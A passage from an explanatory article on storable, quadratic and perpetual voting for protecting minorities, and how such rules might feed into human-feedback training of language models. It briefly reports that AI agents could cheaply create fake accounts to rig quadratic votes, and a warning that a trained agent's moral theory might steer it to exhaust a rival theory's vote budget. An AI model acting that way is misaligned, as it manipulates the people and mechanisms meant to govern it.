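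When Casella and Sanchez used the votes people had actually cast, total welfare fell in 28% of the electorates where a minority won with storable votes, and in 36% of those where one won with quadratic voting. People may have concentrated their votes too much, since 40% chose the single heavy vote and only 24% should have according to the theory. The welfare measure gives everyone the same 100 points, so it can't show whether either system helped people who had more at stake overall.

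### Extra weight for people who keep losing

In perpetual voting, introduced by the computer scientist Martin Lackner, voters say which options they approve of in each decision, and the rule automatically gives more weight to those who have won less often. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) analyses one version in which a voter who has won n decisions has a weight of 1/(n + 1).

Here is what happens over ten decisions in the town where 70 residents always outvoted the other 30:

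| Decision | Weighted votes of the 70 | Weighted votes of the 30 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | Majority |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | Majority |
| 3 | 23.3 | 30 | Minority |
| 4 | 23.3 | 15 | Majority |
| 5 | 17.5 | 15 | Majority |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | Minority |
| 7 | 14 | 10 | Majority |
| 8 | 11.7 | 10 | Majority |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Majority (tie-break) |
| 10 | 8.8 | 10 | Minority |

The minority of 30 wins three decisions out of ten instead of none, and nobody has to guess what the other side will do. But the minority can't choose which three, so it might get its way on the colour of the park benches and lose on the schools.

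Under another version, Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight rises by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. A minority of 40 would then win every other decision, which is more than its share. Perpetual Reset does limit how long anyone can go without winning, but for 100 voters the limit is nearly 200 decisions.

### How people could exploit these systems

Whoever sets the agenda can undo much of the protection by scheduling decisions on which everyone agrees. Suppose the town takes five such decisions first. The rule in the table counts these as wins for everybody, so the 30 then win only one of the next ten disputed decisions. Lackner and Maly show that no rule that counts only wins, or only losses, can both ignore unanimous decisions and be proportional. Lackner's Perpetual Consensus, a more complicated rule, does both.

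Bundling decisions can defeat the purpose of storable and quadratic votes. In the three-decision example, someone could combine the first and third decisions into one package. The package would be worth 4 to everyone, and the remaining decision would be worth 2. If people voted according to their stakes, the 60 would win both.

Voters can also misreport what they want. Under perpetual voting, ten of the 70 could vote against a proposal they liked. It would still pass by 60 to 40, but they would count as losers and keep their full weight for the next decision. With storable votes, people need a different kind of strategy, because they have to decide whether a later decision will be worth saving votes for.

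Collusion is a particular problem for quadratic voting. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10. Someone with enough money could bribe nine others or create nine fake accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than a system with a flat price, and warns that AI agents could create fake accounts cheaply. It adds that if some voters know more than others about which proposal is better, the rising price can lead the better-informed to abstain.

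### What AI training would need

Storable and quadratic votes work only if people can divide a budget of votes among several decisions. Annotators who each judge a single pair of answers have no reason to save any, so they would all use their whole budget on that pair, and the result would be an ordinary majority vote. Developers would have to give each annotator a batch of comparisons with one budget for the whole batch, and track how much of it each person used.

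They could then weight each comparison by the number of votes the annotator gave it. If a minority won by 120 votes to 60, its preferred answer would get a reward ln 2 higher than the majority's. Training would exaggerate this win, as it does when a majority wins. If the model were equally likely to give either answer before training and the KL penalty were weak (λ = 0.1), the trained model would give the minority's answer 99.9% of the time.

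To use perpetual voting, developers would have to check after each round of training whose preferred answers the model now gave, then adjust everyone's voting weight. The same people would also need to keep taking part. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates to stand in for absent voters, but GPT-4o has done poorly at predicting what individual PRISM participants would choose, which is a reason for caution.

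Much of the existing data can't support these methods, because developers have only one comparison from each person or no record of who made each comparison. PRISM and Community Alignment link choices to people, so researchers could use them to simulate perpetual voting, but they couldn't work out how those people would have spent a limited budget of votes.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on human feedback collected through storable, quadratic or perpetual voting. The agents in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) divide 10 points among proposed solutions when answering a question, not during training. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) suggests using proportional rules to combine several language models, perhaps to draft compromise documents.

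The closest application to training uses moral theories as voters. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simple agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means harming someone else. Under one theory, the agent should minimise total harm. Under the other, it should mainly avoid causing harm itself. Each theory had the same budget of votes, which the researchers scaled by their confidence in that theory.

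When there was only one dilemma, both theories used their whole vote budget, so the one held with more confidence won, however much was at stake for the other. When a second dilemma followed, with unknown stakes, the theories learned to save votes if the first mattered little. Training was more stable when the budget used rose linearly with the number of votes than when it rose quadratically. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn, without testing it, that a theory might learn to steer the agent into situations that force the other theory to use up its budget.

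Developers might be able to give minorities a fair share of decisions without tracking who won earlier ones. Feffer and colleagues found that averaging people's moral weights for self-driving cars gave a 30% minority as little as 12.5% of disputed cases. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's weights as an arrow and proposes averaging the arrows' directions instead. The final arrow is the one that minimises the sum of the squared angles between it and everyone's arrows. With two groups, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, and the minority wins 30% of disputed cases, however strongly the groups disagree.

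In three real datasets, people's priorities were similar enough that ordinary averaging was also proportional. The new method did better only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more. The method doesn't let a minority choose which cases to win, and a majority could still gain by exaggerating its views. Developers would need enough comparisons from each person to estimate that person's weights.
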